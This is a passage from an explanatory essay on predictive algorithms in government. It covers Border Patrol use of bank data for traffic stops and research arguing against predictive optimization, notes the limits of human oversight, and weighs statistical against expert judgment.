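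The passages Techdirt quotes show only that an agent reviewed databases and noticed a pattern, which doesn't establish its claim that the government fed bank records in bulk to an algorithm. The lead may have come from software or from a person. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the Border Patrol's parent agency, defended the practice. 404 Media found units in two of the Border Patrol's 20 sectors, and CBP declined to say whether there are more. One documented stop shows how the concealment works, but it can't establish how often any of this happens.

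This is a clear example of function creep, the use of a system or its data for purposes beyond the original one. People use banks to pay bills, and the Border Patrol exists mainly to police the border, so neither purpose covers a traffic stop in Montana. Function creep is hard to prevent because reusing data takes almost no money or effort, and some official usually has a serious problem that the data might help solve. The people who would object often don't know about the new use.

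The most reliable protection is to keep the data from any agency that might misuse it. READI Chicago, for example, kept its participants' information from the police. If an agency does share predictions as leads, an officer who stops a driver because of one should have to record that, and prosecutors should have to disclose it to the driver's lawyer. Someone independent should also check what share of the leads proved correct. Police may object that disclosure would teach traffickers which patterns to avoid. In such cases, a judge could review the details privately, which would protect the method without hiding its existence.

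### The case against building some predictors

Some critics think that no set of limits is good enough for certain models. In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan argue that the problem lies in the whole class of systems that use machine learning to predict an individual's future and then make decisions about that individual based on the prediction. They examined eight prominent examples, including the Allegheny Family Screening Tool and COMPAS, which predicts reoffending.

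They raise seven objections and find that each applies to every example. The evidence on schools, hospitals and police already showed several of them: a good prediction may not lead to a good decision, the recorded outcome may not be the one that matters, and the training data may not match the place where an agency uses the model. They also argue that social outcomes are hard to predict by any method, that technical adjustments can't fix unequal performance between groups, and that people change their behavior to get a better score.

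The remaining objection concerns the cost of appeals. Agencies often buy these systems because they are cheaper than careful human decisions. But a fair system has to let people contest its mistakes, which requires trained staff with time to look at each case. Paying for those staff uses up much of the saving, and without them people have no real remedy. Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should have to show that their system isn't harmful before anyone uses it, since redesigning it won't easily remove the objections.

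The case for limiting what a prediction may trigger is stronger because human review, the most common safeguard, often does little. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that rely on human review and argued that people are generally unable to do what the policies expect of them. Worse, a reviewer's presence can make a faulty system look acceptable. Reviewers may defer too much to a model or, like hospital staff who dismiss alerts, ignore it altogether. Either way, they fail to separate good predictions from bad ones.

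In the earlier invented example, the same list of 555 people was worth +705 a year if it led to offers of help and −13,650 if it led to police visits. If there is more than about a 5% chance in any year that the police will get the list and use it for visits, the agency would do better not to make the list. A 5% annual risk means a 40% chance that the limit fails at least once within ten years. An agency that plans to build a risk score to help people should therefore ask what the harshest plausible use would be, and how likely that use is under a future government or a new police chief.

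### What happens without the model

The main reply is that refusing to use a model doesn't remove prediction from the decision. A judge without a risk score still has to guess whether a defendant will come back to court, and that guess may be worse than the model's. It is also harder to check for bias, because nobody can run a judge's intuition on 10,000 old cases.

There is good evidence that formulas usually predict at least as well as experts. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir and colleagues, 2006) combined 56 years of research on mental health professionals. In the most rigorous studies, statistical methods were about 13% more accurate than the professionals. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, 2018) simulated bail decisions in New York City and estimated that an algorithm could cut crime by defendants awaiting trial by up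 to 25% without jailing more people, or cut the jail population by up to 42% without increasing crime.

The bail result comes from a simulation that assumes judges would follow the algorithm. It also doesn't resolve Stevenson and Mayson's objection that even the riskiest defendants may not be dangerous enough to jail. A better ranking can make an unjustified action more efficient. Still, if a court is going to jail some people regardless, there is no benefit in choosing them less accurately.

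The reply is strongest when somebody has to make the decision anyway. A judge must rule on bail, and Allegheny County's hotline staff must decide what to do about a report. Banning the model there would leave the same decisions to people working from memory and instinct. But some models lead to decisions that nobody was making before. Without financial analysis, the Border Patrol wouldn't have had an agent guess which drivers in Montana were carrying drugs, and it would have had no reason to send anyone after this driver. In such cases the alternative to the model is usually no action, and pointing to human error doesn't justify the new action.

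Instead of a complex model or unaided judgment, an agency can use a short public checklist. A checklist is easier to contest than a complex model and may predict nearly as well, as the ten-fact model of shooting victims did in Chicago. An agency can also offer a service to everyone or hold a lottery. These options won't suit every decision, since a hospital can't choose by lottery whom to treat for sepsis.

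Refusing to build a predictor makes most sense when it would create new grounds for severe action, the people affected couldn't find out about it, and a policy change could quickly put it to a different use. A secret score for drivers meets all three conditions, while a model that chooses among acne creams meets none, as long as the list of creams stays short and the patient knows whether a person or a model wrote the prescription.
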